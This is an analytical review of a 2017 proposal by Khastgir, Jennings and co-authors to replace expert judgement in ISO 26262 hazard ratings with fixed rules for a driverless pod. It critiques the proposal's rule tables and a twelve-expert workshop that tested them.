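# Paul Jennings and the objectification of hazard analysis for automated driving systems

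## Why can experts rate the same vehicle hazard differently under ISO 26262?

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Manufacturers who follow it rate how dangerous each malfunction of a system could be, and the rating determines how strictly they have to develop that system. This rating step is called Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA). In *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) argued that experts rate the same hazard differently and that the standard leaves them too much room to do so. They proposed fixed rules for turning measurable quantities, such as speed and time to collision (the time until impact if both parties keep their current speed and path), into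 ratings, and tried the rules on twelve functional safety experts.

The paper came out online in *Safety Science* in April 2017. Its five authors are Siddartha Khastgir, who led the work, Stewart Birrell, Gunwant Dhadyalla, Håkan Sivencrona and Paul Jennings, who is listed last. Jennings is a physicist who in those years headed research on intelligent vehicles at WMG, an engineering department of the University of Warwick. An October 2018 press release, WMG's *New £2.7m research programme will use Artificial Intelligence powered pedestrians*, gives his title as Head of Intelligent Vehicles, and WMG's *Our People* now lists him as Pro-Dean (Director) Research. His remarks in the 2018 release are about simulation, and those in WMG's *Accelerating the safe deployment of automated driving technologies* (2022) are about regulation. Jennings appears to have published no statement of his own on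 HARA, so the proposal is best credited to all five authors.

### How a hazardous event gets its rating

Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that functional safety concerns only hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions. Harm means injury to people, so damage to the car does not count. The standard does not cover a system that works as its engineers intended but whose intended behaviour is dangerous. It allows some risk to remain, but not unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society would judge unacceptable.

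HARA comes early, when engineers have described what a system should do but have not settled the technical details. They begin by listing malfunctions that could lead to a hazard, which is a potential source of harm. To find these, they may brainstorm, work through how each part can fail, or look at records of past quality problems. Next they consider each malfunction in different driving situations. A hazardous event is a hazard combined with a situation in which it could cause harm. For example, a fault that makes a car brake hard with no command from the driver may hurt nobody in an empty car park, but it is a hazardous event on a motorway with traffic behind.

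Engineers then give each hazardous event three ratings. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and controllability is how likely the driver or others at risk are to avoid the harm. The 2011 edition uses the following classes.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
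| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | 99% or more of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries | A few times a year for most drivers | 90% or more can usually avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can usually avoid harm |
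| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive | (no such class) |

The controllability scale is easy to misread, because a high number means that the event is hard to control.

A second table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The levels run from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. The rating below A is QM, for "quality management", which carries no ISO 26262 safety requirements.

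| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

An event rated S3, E4 and C3 gets ASIL D, and one rated S2, E4 and C2 gets ASIL B. Schildbach points out that the table amounts to adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A zero on any scale also gives QM.

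Because the classes are added together, small disagreements can change the rating. Above QM, a difference of one class on one scale changes it by one level. If one team rates a hazard S3/E4/C3 and another rates it S2/E3/C2, they differ by only one class on each scale, but the first arrives at ASIL D and the second at ASIL A.

That difference costs money, as Khastgir and colleagues illustrate with the standard's list of software tests. Back-to-back tests, which compare the finished code with the model behind it, go from "recommended" to "highly recommended" at ASIL C, and they describe the added cost as considerable. Tests that deliberately inject faults go from "recommended" to "highly recommended" at ASIL D. Hardware targets also tighten. Schildbach puts the target for dangerous random hardware failures at 100 per billion hours of operation for ASIL B and C, and 10 for ASIL D.

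One cautious judgement at the start can also make much of the later work more expensive, because a high rating carries through the design. Engineers derive one or more safety goals from each hazardous event, and every requirement takes on the highest ASIL among the goals it serves. Pieces of software that share a control unit must all meet the highest level present, unless the developer can show that they cannot interfere with one another.

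### Where the experts' own judgement comes in

Jennings and his co-authors mainly criticise ISO 26262 for giving classes and sample tables but no method for assigning a particular event to a class. Experts therefore have to rely on a "mental model", a picture of how the hazard would unfold that each expert forms from knowledge, experience and surroundings. In *On the validation of risk analysis* (2010), Rosqvist had already stressed the role of the expert's mental model when assessing probabilities.

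An expert's picture of a hazard can be incomplete in how the hazard is structured, which parameters matter to it, and how probable their values are. Suppose a car brakes by itself on the motorway. One engineer imagines a lorry too close behind to stop, and rates the event S3 and C3. Another imagines a car at a normal distance whose driver usually brakes in time and otherwise hits at a modest speed, and rates it S2 and C2. Both choose E4 because they think cars drive in traffic like this on almost every trip. The first engineer's ratings give ASIL D and the second's give ASIL B, although neither has misapplied the standard.

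Disagreement between experts or teams over the same event is inter-rater variation. The authors also describe intra-rater variation, in which one expert or team rates the same event differently at different times because they give more weight to different considerations. They cite a 2016 study by Ergai and colleagues of a scheme for classifying human error in past accidents. Training made the classifications more reliable, but significant variation of both kinds remained. This evidence is indirect, since classifying the causes of a past accident is a different task from rating a hypothetical one. Direct evidence about HARA had to come from the authors' own workshop.

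The percentages in the controllability scale are less exact in practice than they look. To choose between C1 and C2, an expert has to know whether 99% of drivers would avoid the harm or only, say, 95%. Without a trial of that specific event, the expert can only guess how drivers would react to the surprise. The authors consider the classification vague for this reason, and they seem right, because a precise threshold does little to help experts agree if nobody has measured the percentage of drivers who would avoid the harm.

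They also think cost pressure can make ratings inconsistent, because a higher ASIL means more work and the industry therefore always has a motive to rate low. They offer no data on how often this happens. Cost pressure produces disagreement only where it affects some teams more than others. If every company lowered its ratings by the same amount, their experts would agree perfectly but all be wrong. Liability may encourage higher ratings. Schildbach notes that ISO 26262 is not itself law in the United States or the European Union, but that a manufacturer facing a claim in the United States has a much stronger case if its safety work matched the industry's best practice.

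Automation adds a difficulty that better-trained experts could not remove. Controllability was conceived with a driver in mind, and Khastgir and colleagues observe that the argument changes when there is no driver to fall back on. Schildbach says controllability will generally rise to C3 in vehicles that drive themselves, because the person inside may be unable to take over. This matters because three of the twelve combinations of severity and exposure in the ASIL table lead to an ASIL when the event is C1, and nine do when it is C3.

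Experts can disagree about the controllability of a driverless shuttle because the definition also covers "other persons potentially at risk". A pedestrian can sometimes step out of the shuttle's way, so an expert who counts the pedestrian may choose a lower class than one who looks only for a driver. Rating every event C3 would end the disagreement, but it would ignore the pedestrian's ability to avoid harm. The authors' rules instead tie controllability to the vehicle's speed, braking and distance from the obstacle, and other researchers have since proposed further replacements.

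The authors consider exposure more subjective than severity and controllability. They treat severity and controllability as attributes of the system, but exposure as a construct that depends on the expert's knowledge, because that knowledge determines the probability the expert assigns. This distinction gives them a reason to expect that rules can work. If a vehicle of a certain mass and speed does a certain amount of harm, a rule can be based on that fact even if experts guess at it differently.

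The distinction is not convincing as it stands. How badly a collision injures someone depends on who is hit and how, as well as on the vehicle. Exposure is the rating best suited to counting, since one can record how often cars drive on motorways or in rain. An expert's estimate of that frequency may be poor, but so may an estimate of how many drivers would brake in time.

The second edition did not obviously close the gap. In ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the part that contains HARA still has an "informative" annex on the subject, which in ISO's usage means that it gives guidance, not requirements. The foreword's list of the main changes since 2011 includes requirements for trucks, buses and motorcycles and guidance on semiconductors, but no new method for rating hazardous events. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a set of slides from 2024 by the British engineering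 company HORIBA MIRA, describes ISO 26262 as a framework for what to do but not necessarily how, and reports that companies still differ in how they understand and apply it.

A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation, and HORIBA MIRA expected it to be published in late 2027. According to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, the HARA part is due to be renamed "Product development at the item level". In October 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of another part, which covers supporting processes.

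### Agreement and correctness

The authors focus on reliability, which is whether repeating an analysis gives the same result. A reliable analysis can still lack validity, or correctness. For example, a rule that assigned ASIL D to every event would be perfectly reliable but wrong for most events.

Aven and Heide (2009), in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis*, examined how far risk analysis meets these two standards of scientific quality. Khastgir and colleagues take from them three kinds of reliability:

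- R1: the same method gives the same result when someone runs it again.
- R2: different teams get identical results when they use the same methods and data.
- R3: different teams get identical results when they share only the scope and aims of the analysis, and are free to choose their methods and data.

R3 is the most demanding, and it resembles the situation of two companies analysing the same kind of system under ISO 26262, because the standard prescribes no rating method. The work mainly addresses R2 and R3, which concern variation between teams. A shared set of rules would in effect reduce R3 to R2 by giving both teams the same method, but they would still need the same data and have to interpret the rules in the same way.

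Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2016) found in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* that different teams of experts had produced significantly different results when using quantitative risk analysis, which expresses risk in numbers and is common in several other industries. They argued that prescribing one method could narrow the spread and make results easier to compare, but would not establish that the results were accurate. They also found that researchers had paid much less attention to the validity of these analyses than their wide use warranted. Khastgir and colleagues accept the point and leave the validity of their own rules to future work. This is a serious gap in a safety process because a wrong rating that everyone agrees on is likely to pass unnoticed, whereas a disagreement may at least lead someone to ask why the ratings differ.

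### The aids that already existed

By 2017, engineers could consult J2980, a guide from SAE International, an engineering society that publishes vehicle standards. The guide, SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2015), offers a method and worked results for finding an ASIL, but only for collision hazards in systems that control the motion of passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. According to Khastgir and colleagues, it has one table that derives severity from measurable quantities, namely speed and type of collision. They consider these parameters too few, and they found no guidance in it on exposure or controllability. The current version, SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), still covers only collision hazards of motion control systems.

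Germany's automotive industry association, the VDA, publishes tables that, as Schildbach describes, give suitable exposure values for a wide range of driving situations. Khastgir and colleagues do not discuss these tables, although they are relevant to the claim that exposure is the rating most open to subjective judgement. Analysts can look up how often cars drive on wet roads, but they must still decide how narrowly to describe the hazardous event. Two people can use the same table correctly and still assign different exposure classes, because one might rate "braking on a wet road" and the other "braking on a wet road, in a bend, at night", which is rarer.

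Khastgir and colleagues also considered a remedy that needs no tables, Veland and Aven's 2015 suggestion that a second team carry out the analysis independently and check the first team's biases and assumptions. They see merit in the idea but reject it as impractical for car makers, who could not spare the time or people under tight deadlines and budgets. They give no figures for what a second team would cost, or for what an ASIL that is too low might cost later. A second team can also notice that the first has forgotten the cyclist or assumed a dry road, while a table of speeds and distances only rates whatever event the analysts enter. But two teams that disagree still need a way to decide between their ratings, and the standard does not supply one.

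## How do the rules turn speeds and distances into a rating?

Khastgir and colleagues offered their rule-set as the missing way to decide the ratings. They wrote it for one driverless pod, which has a top speed of 25 km/h and an emergency stop button but no steering wheel, pedals or trained safety driver. An analyst uses the pod's speed, the type of obstacle and a few other inputs to look up severity in one table and controllability in another, then reads the ASIL from the table in ISO 26262 as usual.

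### Building the tables

The authors started from a hazard analysis of the pod that independent functional safety experts had carried out for UK Autodrive, a British project. They noted which quantities, such as speed and acceleration, helped to classify the events in it, and added others from published research on injuries, drivers' braking reactions and controllability. This gave them eight parameters for severity and seven for controllability. They condensed the list for their workshop and asked independent experts to comment on the shorter version.

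| Rating | Kept in the condensed rules | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Type of obstacle, vehicle speed, speed of the oncoming object | Type of impact (head-on, side and so on), slope, gap between required and delivered torque, maximum acceleration or deceleration, vehicle mass |
| Controllability | Vehicle speed, time to collision, distance to the obstacle, maximum deceleration | Availability of a safe area, road friction, slope |

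They explain that they dropped secondary parameters whose effect on the rating nobody had tested experimentally. But they do not show how the thresholds they kept follow from experiments. The paper cites a good deal of research on braking and injury without deriving any cell from it.

Leaving out mass does little harm if every event involves the same pod, although it would matter if someone applied the rules to a bus. Leaving out the type of impact is more serious, because a head-on collision and a glancing one at the same speeds get the same class.

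The authors wrote no rules for exposure. They had analysed the same hazards with a different set of experts and concluded that exposure would almost certainly be E4, the highest class. The omission is surprising, since they consider exposure the most subjective of the three ratings. If they are right about E4, severity and controllability alone decide the ASIL.

The severity rules cover pedestrians, cyclists, other vehicles and infrastructure. In the pedestrian rules, the paper gives the pedestrian's speed as under 2, under 6 and under 12 km/h, which makes sense only as three successive bands.

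| Pod speed | Pedestrian approaching at under 2 km/h | 2 to under 6 km/h | 6 to under 12 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 11 km/h | S0 | S1 | S1 |
| 11 to 16 km/h | S1 | S2 | S2 |
| Over 16 km/h | S2 | S3 | S3 |

Controllability depends on how hard the pod can brake in an emergency. The next table is for a pod that can brake at 0.4 to 0.8 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity.

| Distance to obstacle | Time to collision | Pod under 11 km/h | Pod at 11 to 16 km/h | Pod over 16 km/h |
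|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 m | Under 1 s | C2 | C1 | C3 |
| Under 6 m | 1 to 2 s | C1 | C1 | C2 |
| Under 6 m | Over 2 s | C1 | C0 | C2 |
| Over 6 m | Under 1 s | C2 | C1 | C2 |
| Over 6 m | 1 to 2 s | C0 | C0 | C2 |
| Over 6 m | Over 2 s | C1 | C0 | C1 |

A second set of values applies to pods that brake at less than 0.4 g. Each value is one class higher than the corresponding value above, up to a maximum of C3.

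### A pod and a pedestrian

Suppose the pod is travelling at 20 km/h and can brake at 0.5 g. A pedestrian 8 m ahead is walking towards it at 5 km/h. The gap closes at 25 km/h, or about 6.9 m per second, so the time to collision is about 1.15 seconds. The severity table gives S3 and the controllability table gives C2. With an exposure rating of E4, the result is ASIL C.

Two small changes to the scene give very different results.

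| Pod speed | Pedestrian, 8 m away | Time to collision | Severity | Controllability | Result with E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | Walking towards it at 5 km/h | 1.15 s | S3 | C2 | ASIL C |
| 20 km/h | Standing still | 1.44 s | S2 | C2 | ASIL B |
| 15 km/h | Walking towards it at 5 km/h | 1.44 s | S2 | C0 | No ASIL |

The last two rows have the same distance, closing speed, time to collision and severity, and they leave the pod about the same time to react. At 0.5 g the pod needs 3.1 m to stop from 20 km/h, so with a standing pedestrian it can wait almost 0.9 seconds before braking. From 15 km/h it stops in 1.8 m, but the pedestrian keeps walking while it brakes, so it can again wait about 0.9 seconds. The 20 km/h event still gets ASIL B and the 15 km/h event gets no ASIL, because the threshold is 16 km/h.

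That threshold appears in both tables, so crossing it can change two ratings at once. With the pedestrian walking, a pod at 16 km/h gets S2 and C0, and a pod at 17 km/h gets S3 and C2. One extra kilometre per hour takes the event from no ASIL to ASIL C. Two analysts using these tables therefore have to agree very closely on the pod's speed at impact, although they no longer have to agree on how bad the collision would be.

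Other reasonable rules would give different ratings. Using C3, which Schildbach expects for self-driving vehicles, would move the 15 km/h case from no ASIL to ASIL C. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis by language models, includes a simple baseline rule that gives S3 to any event involving a pedestrian or cyclist. Under the pod's rules, hitting a standing pedestrian at 10 km/h gets S0, meaning no injuries. Both rules are repeatable, but they would give this collision the highest and lowest severity ratings, respectively.

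### Problems inside the tables

Khastgir and colleagues do not report checking the entries against one another. The following comparisons, which are not theirs, show several problems.

A sensible rule should not give a better rating to a worse situation. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, make this a condition for any new way of calculating controllability, and call it monotonicity. The pod's table does not meet this condition, because at distances beyond 6 m and speeds under 11 km/h, a pod with 1 to 2 seconds to collision gets C0, while a pod with more than 2 seconds gets the worse rating of C1.

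Speed is also a problem, because in four of the six combinations of distance and time, a pod under 11 km/h gets a worse rating than one at 11 to 16 km/h. For a pod at 10 km/h with a cyclist 20 m away and approaching at 18 km/h, the rules give S2 and C1, hence ASIL A. If the cyclist is only 10 m away, controllability falls to C0 and the rules assign no ASIL. They also assign none if the cyclist is 20 m away but the pod is travelling at 12 km/h.

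Braking could explain why a slower pod sometimes gets a worse rating, but not why the fastest pods generally get the worst. If distance and time to collision stay the same, more of the closing speed comes from the cyclist when the pod is slower, so the pod's own brakes can do less about it. By that reasoning, the fastest pods should get the best ratings. Swapping the two lower speed bands would remove every speed reversal, which suggests a mistake in preparing the table, but we can't be sure without a derivation of the entries. The swap would also leave the reversal in time to collision, though in a different speed band.

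Four of the 18 cells cannot apply to a stationary obstacle, because any two of distance, closing speed and time to collision determine the third. A pod doing at least 11 km/h covers 6 m in less than 2 seconds, so it cannot be within 6 m of a wall and more than 2 seconds from hitting it. A pod doing 16 km/h or less cannot be over 6 m from a wall and under 1 second from impact. These cells can apply to a moving obstacle, so they are not necessarily mistakes. A cyclist riding ahead in the same direction can be within 6 m and more than 2 seconds from being hit, and one approaching fast can be over 6 m away and under 1 second from impact. But the paper does not explain which cells are meant for which obstacles.

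The severity table treats the pod's speed and the pedestrian's speed differently. A pod and a runner each moving at 10 km/h collide at a combined 20 km/h, and the event gets S1. A pod at 17 km/h and a walker at 3 km/h also collide at 20 km/h, but that event gets S3. This may be justified, since a faster pod is more likely to throw someone to the ground or run over them, but the authors do not explain it. The table also has no severity class for a cyclist approaching at 20 km/h or more, which is not an unusual speed. A pedestrian who crosses in front of the pod is walking but not "oncoming", so one analyst might enter 5 km/h and another 0. If the pod is moving faster than 16 km/h, the first would get S3 and the second S2.

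The largest problem is that the rules use the pod's own braking performance to rate how controllable a malfunction is. The authors list braking, torque management and route planning among the functions that could cause the hazard. If the brakes have failed, the pod's normal braking performance is no evidence that anyone can avoid the collision. An analyst could enter zero and use the table for braking under 0.4 g, which has no lower limit. But then a pod with no brakes, heading at 15 km/h for a pedestrian 10 m away, gets S1 and C1. With E4, the rating is QM, so ISO 26262 would impose no safety requirements for the fault.

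However, the 2018 edition of the standard requires analysts to rate a system without its internal safety mechanisms and to choose the higher class wherever there is reasonable doubt, according to Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke (2020) in *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development*. Whether emergency braking counts as an internal mechanism depends on where the engineers draw the system's boundary. If it is inside, the rules give credit for braking that the analysis should leave out. Shinde and colleagues warn about a related error, in which engineers use a fallback twice, first to lower the controllability class and then as the safety measure that satisfies the resulting ASIL. They would allow this only if the availability of the fallback is part of the system's definition and the engineers can justify it for the event in question.

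Time to collision has a similar weakness here. It assumes constant speeds, but one form of the hazard is a pod that accelerates when it should not, and so arrives sooner than calculated. Unintended braking fits the table even less well. Hard braking makes a collision from behind more difficult to avoid, but the table gives better ratings to pods that brake harder.

### A vehicle that works out its own ASIL

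In October 2017, six months after the rule-set appeared online, its five authors and Peter Billing of the Swedish company Qamcom presented a more ambitious use of the idea at a conference in Yokohama. *Introducing ASIL inspired dynamic tactical safety decision framework for automated vehicles* (Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a vehicle should compute an ASIL for its situation while driving, then change how it drives to lower it.

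The idea came partly from the chemical industry, where engineers had criticised conventional risk analysis for being "frozen in time" and had begun updating it with live data from the plant. In a related argument from 2016, Johansson and Nilsson proposed that engineers write each safety requirement for a car's perception system four times, once for each ASIL, because the right driving style depends on the level of confidence in what the system detects ahead.

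The framework has five parts:

1. **Item definition.** Engineers define the function and the reduced modes in which it could keep running.
2. **Hazardous event detection.** The vehicle recognises that a particular hazardous event could now occur.
3. **Objectification of HARA.** Engineers supply rules that turn measured quantities into severity, exposure and controllability ratings. The paper reprints the pedestrian severity table as a sample, with the same values.
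4. **Real-time ASIL determination.** The vehicle measures those quantities and applies the rules.
5. **Decision and control.** The vehicle chooses a countermeasure that it is currently able to carry out, such as a different speed or following distance. This changes the mode from part 1, and the ASIL with it.

The aim is to keep the function available with reduced capability when it would otherwise be switched off. An ASIL normally sets how rigorously engineers must develop a system, and that work can't be redone while the car is driving. The live value is instead a risk score on the ASIL scale, which is why the paper's title calls the framework "ASIL inspired". Exposure is also an odd measure here, because it normally describes how often a vehicle gets into a situation, and this vehicle is already in it.

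Khastgir and colleagues illustrate the framework with a car that has radar-based adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead, and automatic emergency braking. The car is travelling at 72 km/h, 40 m behind one car and 20 m in front of another. Its radar can falsely detect water spray as a vehicle, making the car brake at 0.8 g and the car behind run into it. The authors rate this S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D.

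The car then speeds up and pulls away from the one behind. According to the authors, this lowers severity to S2 and controllability to C2. Exposure stays at E4, and the ASIL falls from D to B.

The direction of the change is plausible. At 72 km/h a car covers 20 m in one second, so if both cars can brake equally hard, the driver behind has one second to react. Moving forward until both gaps are 30 m would give that driver half a second more. But the paper does not specify how much faster the car should go, how large the new gap would be, or which thresholds it would cross. It lists the parameters (vehicle type, relative distance, relative speed and acceleration or deceleration) but not the rules for this case. The pod's table cannot be the source, because it contains no C3 for a vehicle that brakes at 0.4 to 0.8 g and is more than 6 m from the obstacle.

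The paper acknowledges that speeding up helps only until a frontal collision becomes a new hazardous event. It notes that the car could instead slow down to open the gap ahead, but that the two options conflict and the car would have to find the best compromise. Slowing down would bring the car behind closer and make the original hazard worse. A car that lowers the ASIL of one event at a time could therefore reduce the risk of a rear collision while raising the risk of a frontal one. It would need to rate both collisions together, and the paper does not show how.

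The second limit they admit is that everything depends on detecting the hazardous event, and the detector would itself have to meet ASIL D. In the example, the detector has to recognise water spray. If it could do this reliably, the car might also be able to ignore the false radar reading and not brake at all. The case study does not consider this simpler remedy.

Five years later, *Detecting Hazardous Events* (Xiao, Gonçalves Geiger and colleagues, 2022), a study from Jennings's own department, found many competing detection methods and still no consensus. Only one of the eight datasets it reviewed included near misses, which is a handicap for this kind of framework because it has to detect danger before a crash happens.

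Even with a perfect detector, someone would still have to decide what to measure. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, argue that physical measures such as time to collision are not enough for human-like risk assessment, because they ignore how road users respond to one another. In the cruise control case, the driver behind might also speed up, and then the gap would not grow. The 2017 example assumes that the other two cars hold a constant speed, and its authors left real-world implementation to later papers.

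## Did the rules make experts agree?

Three groups of experts using the rules gave the same ASIL only once, for one hazardous event in the last round of a workshop. In the other three comparisons made with the rules, each group gave a different level. Khastgir and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the approach "demonstrated reduction in variation". Their results only weakly support this claim, because it depends heavily on a single rating and because the experts had more time to talk to one another as the workshop went on.

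### Twelve experts and a pod

All twelve participants had experience of functional safety in cars, so their disagreements are unlikely to have come from ignorance of ISO 26262. Eight described themselves as functional safety specialists and had taken part in the international committee discussions on the standard. The other four were development or systems engineers who applied functional safety in their work. The participants came from North America and Europe. Nine worked for suppliers, two for vehicle manufacturers and one in research.

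The authors divided them into three groups of four and ran four rounds of 25 minutes each. They modelled the workshop on the World Café, a discussion format in which people move between tables. In every round, each group had to agree on severity, exposure, controllability and an ASIL for the same two hazardous events:

- **The pedestrian event:** the pod travels into a pedestrian or cyclist.
- **The braking event:** the pod brakes when it should not.

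The authors had written the rules for this pod. They asked participants to assume that the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, written for passenger cars, applied to it.

In rounds 1 and 2 the groups worked without rules. Before round 3 the researchers handed out the condensed rules for severity and controllability and explained how to use them. They told participants not to question whether the rules were valid, but let them interpret the wording. There were no rules for exposure.

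After rounds 1 and 3, the researchers reshuffled the groups so that each had at least two new members. Each group kept its moderator throughout. Nobody changed groups between rounds 2 and 3, so those rounds can be used to compare the same people without the rules in round 2 and with them in round 3.

### The ASIL ratings

The authors state some of the ratings directly, and the others follow from the differences they describe. For three of the results obtained with the rules, they report only how far apart the groups were.

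| Round | Rules | Groups | Pedestrian event | Braking event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Original | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | Reshuffled | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Same as round 2 | Three different levels, at most two apart | Three different levels, at most two apart |
| 4 | Yes | Reshuffled | Three different levels, at most two apart | A, A, A |

The first two rounds are good evidence for the authors' complaint about current practice. In round 2, experienced people who had heard the same briefing gave the pedestrian event ratings from QM, which carries no ISO 26262 safety requirements, to ASIL C, the second-strictest level. Three groups are too few to estimate how often teams in industry disagree by this much, but they show that specialists can.

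The researchers expected the rules to bring the groups closer to agreement in round 3, but they acknowledge that the opposite happened. In round 2, two of the three groups agreed on each event. In round 3, with the same members and the new rules, no two groups agreed on either event. The widest gap between groups shrank from three levels to two for the pedestrian event but grew from one to two for the braking event.

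Round 4 was better. All three groups gave the braking event ASIL A, although they still gave three different levels to the pedestrian event.

### What the groups disagreed about

The agreement in round 4 looks weaker when the ratings behind the ASILs are compared. All three groups reached ASIL A for the braking event, but they did not agree on its severity, meaning how badly it could hurt someone. Two groups apparently rated it S1 in all four rounds. The third started at S1, moved to S2, then to S3 when the rules were introduced, and returned to S2 in round 4.

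This is possible because several combinations of classes give the same level. ASIL A requires the three class numbers to add up to 7, and five combinations with S1 or S2 do.

| Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E4 | C2 | ASIL A |
| S1 | E3 | C3 | ASIL A |
| S2 | E4 | C1 | ASIL A |
| S2 | E3 | C2 | ASIL A |
| S2 | E2 | C3 | ASIL A |

A group that chose S2 could reach the same ASIL as a group that chose S1 only if it rated exposure or controllability lower, so their shared ASIL A depended on at least two disagreements that cancelled out. This may not matter to a manufacturer at first, because the ASIL determines the work. But suppose one group has S1, E4 and C2, another has S2, E4 and C1, and a braking test then convinces both that C2 is right. The first group stays at ASIL A and the second moves to ASIL B.

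Agreement on the pedestrian event's severity fell instead. In round 2, without rules, all three groups chose S3. With rules, two changed to S2 and one stayed at S3. The split was the same in round 4, although a different group chose S3.

The severity rules allow this split because, when the pod is travelling above 16 km/h, the class depends on how fast the pedestrian is approaching. The event description, "Pod travels into pedestrian / cyclist", specifies neither speed. The braking event has the same problem. If a group imagined another vehicle running into a pod travelling above 16 km/h, the rules would give S1, S2 or S3 depending on the other vehicle's speed. In round 3, two groups chose S1 and the third chose S3. The paper does not include the speeds each group assumed, but all three could have read the table correctly and still disagreed.

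For both events, controllability ratings varied more with the rules than without them. The authors suggest that the groups interpreted the rules differently. The variation probably also grew because the controllability table needs four inputs, none of which the event descriptions supply. Before the groups had the rules, they could reason broadly that a pod without a driver is hard to control. Afterwards, each group had to invent a detailed scene, and small differences between scenes could change the rating by a class or more.

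The exposure ratings surprised the authors most. They had expected everyone to choose E4, but exposure ratings varied more than severity or controllability ratings for the pedestrian event and in the first two rounds of the braking event. Exposure ratings varied least only in rounds 3 and 4 of the braking event.

Exposure may also explain the workshop's largest disagreement, in which one group rated the pedestrian event QM in round 2 while the other two rated it ASIL C. All three had chosen S3, so severity doesn't explain the difference. With S3, a group gets QM only if it rates exposure at E2 or lower, or controllability at C0. Exposure is the more likely cause because it varied so widely. If so, the groups disagreed about the one rating for which the authors had decided no rule was necessary. The authors have since said they would add exposure rules in future workshops.

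The workshop also offered a small test of intra-rater variation, since the groups were identical in rounds 2 and 3 and had no exposure rules in either. Their exposure ratings showed no sign of it, but this is weak evidence of consistency because a group will probably remember a rating it has just settled on. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes the workshop's low reliability as "intra-rater variation", which looks like a mistake, since the disagreements it reports are between groups.

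### Did the rules cause the agreement?

Comparing the groups in pairs is one way to check the abstract's claim. Three groups make three pairs, so each round has six comparisons across the two events.

| Round | Pairs with the same ASIL | Average gap between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no rules | 0 of 6 | 1.33 levels |
| 2, no rules | 2 of 6 | 1.33 levels |
| 3, rules | 0 of 6 | 1.33 levels |
| 4, rules | 3 of 6 | 0.67 levels |

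The gap averaged 1.33 levels across the rounds without rules and 1.0 across the rounds with rules, so the variation fell. But if the group that gave the pedestrian event QM in round 2 had given it ASIL B instead, the average without rules would also have been 1.0.

The timing also does not suggest that the rules made experts agree. Agreement rose after both reshuffles, once without rules and once with them, and fell when the rules were introduced. Reshuffling alone could produce agreement, because people who change groups bring the arguments and assumptions of their previous group. By round 4 the participants had discussed the same two events for 75 minutes. They had also practised using the rules for one round, which may have helped. The workshop cannot separate these effects, because no group continued without rules in rounds 3 and 4.

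The three groups may also have agreed on the braking event by chance. If each had picked QM, A or B at random, all three would have matched in one round out of nine on average, and in at least one of the four rounds about 38% of the time. Experts do not pick at random, but the calculation suggests that one match among three groups proves little. The authors ran no statistical test. They describe the change for the pedestrian event as a "visual decrease in variation", meaning that the ratings look closer together on a graph.

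Twelve experts took part, but each round produced only three ratings per event. After the first round, the groups were no longer independent of one another, because their members had already influenced each other. The fixed moderators could also have affected the ratings. The group whose severity rating for the braking event kept differing from the others had the same moderator throughout, while its other members changed.

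The paper's wording is more careful outside the abstract. The paper says it is not known whether ratings would ever converge, and that the rules have the "potential" to make them more reliable. The evidence fits this wording much better than the abstract's.

### Why the rules left room for disagreement

Jennings and his colleagues mainly attribute the disagreement to incomplete rules. The condensed version left out the type of collision, for example, so the experts made their own assumptions about it. The researchers say they had not foreseen this.

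They also found that the groups started from different assumptions about the pod and the hazard, which led to different severity and controllability ratings. The independent experts who first analysed the pod for UK Autodrive had full information about it. The workshop participants had much less, and some asked for more.

Adding parameters solves the problem of missing rules but not of missing information. A rule with a column for the type of collision stops experts from assuming a type without saying so, but they still have to choose which one to enter. If the organisers had also specified the speeds, distance and braking, the groups would have had little to do except read the tables, and they would probably have agreed. But in a real HARA, engineers have to choose the scene themselves, and two companies could choose differently.

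The third explanation is that participants had too little training. The authors saw from the discussion notes that participants found the method hard to apply, and they planned a longer introduction with worked examples. They also hope that rules will allow less experienced people to carry out HARA reliably. But if specialists struggled with a shortened version, beginners would presumably need a good deal of help with the full one.

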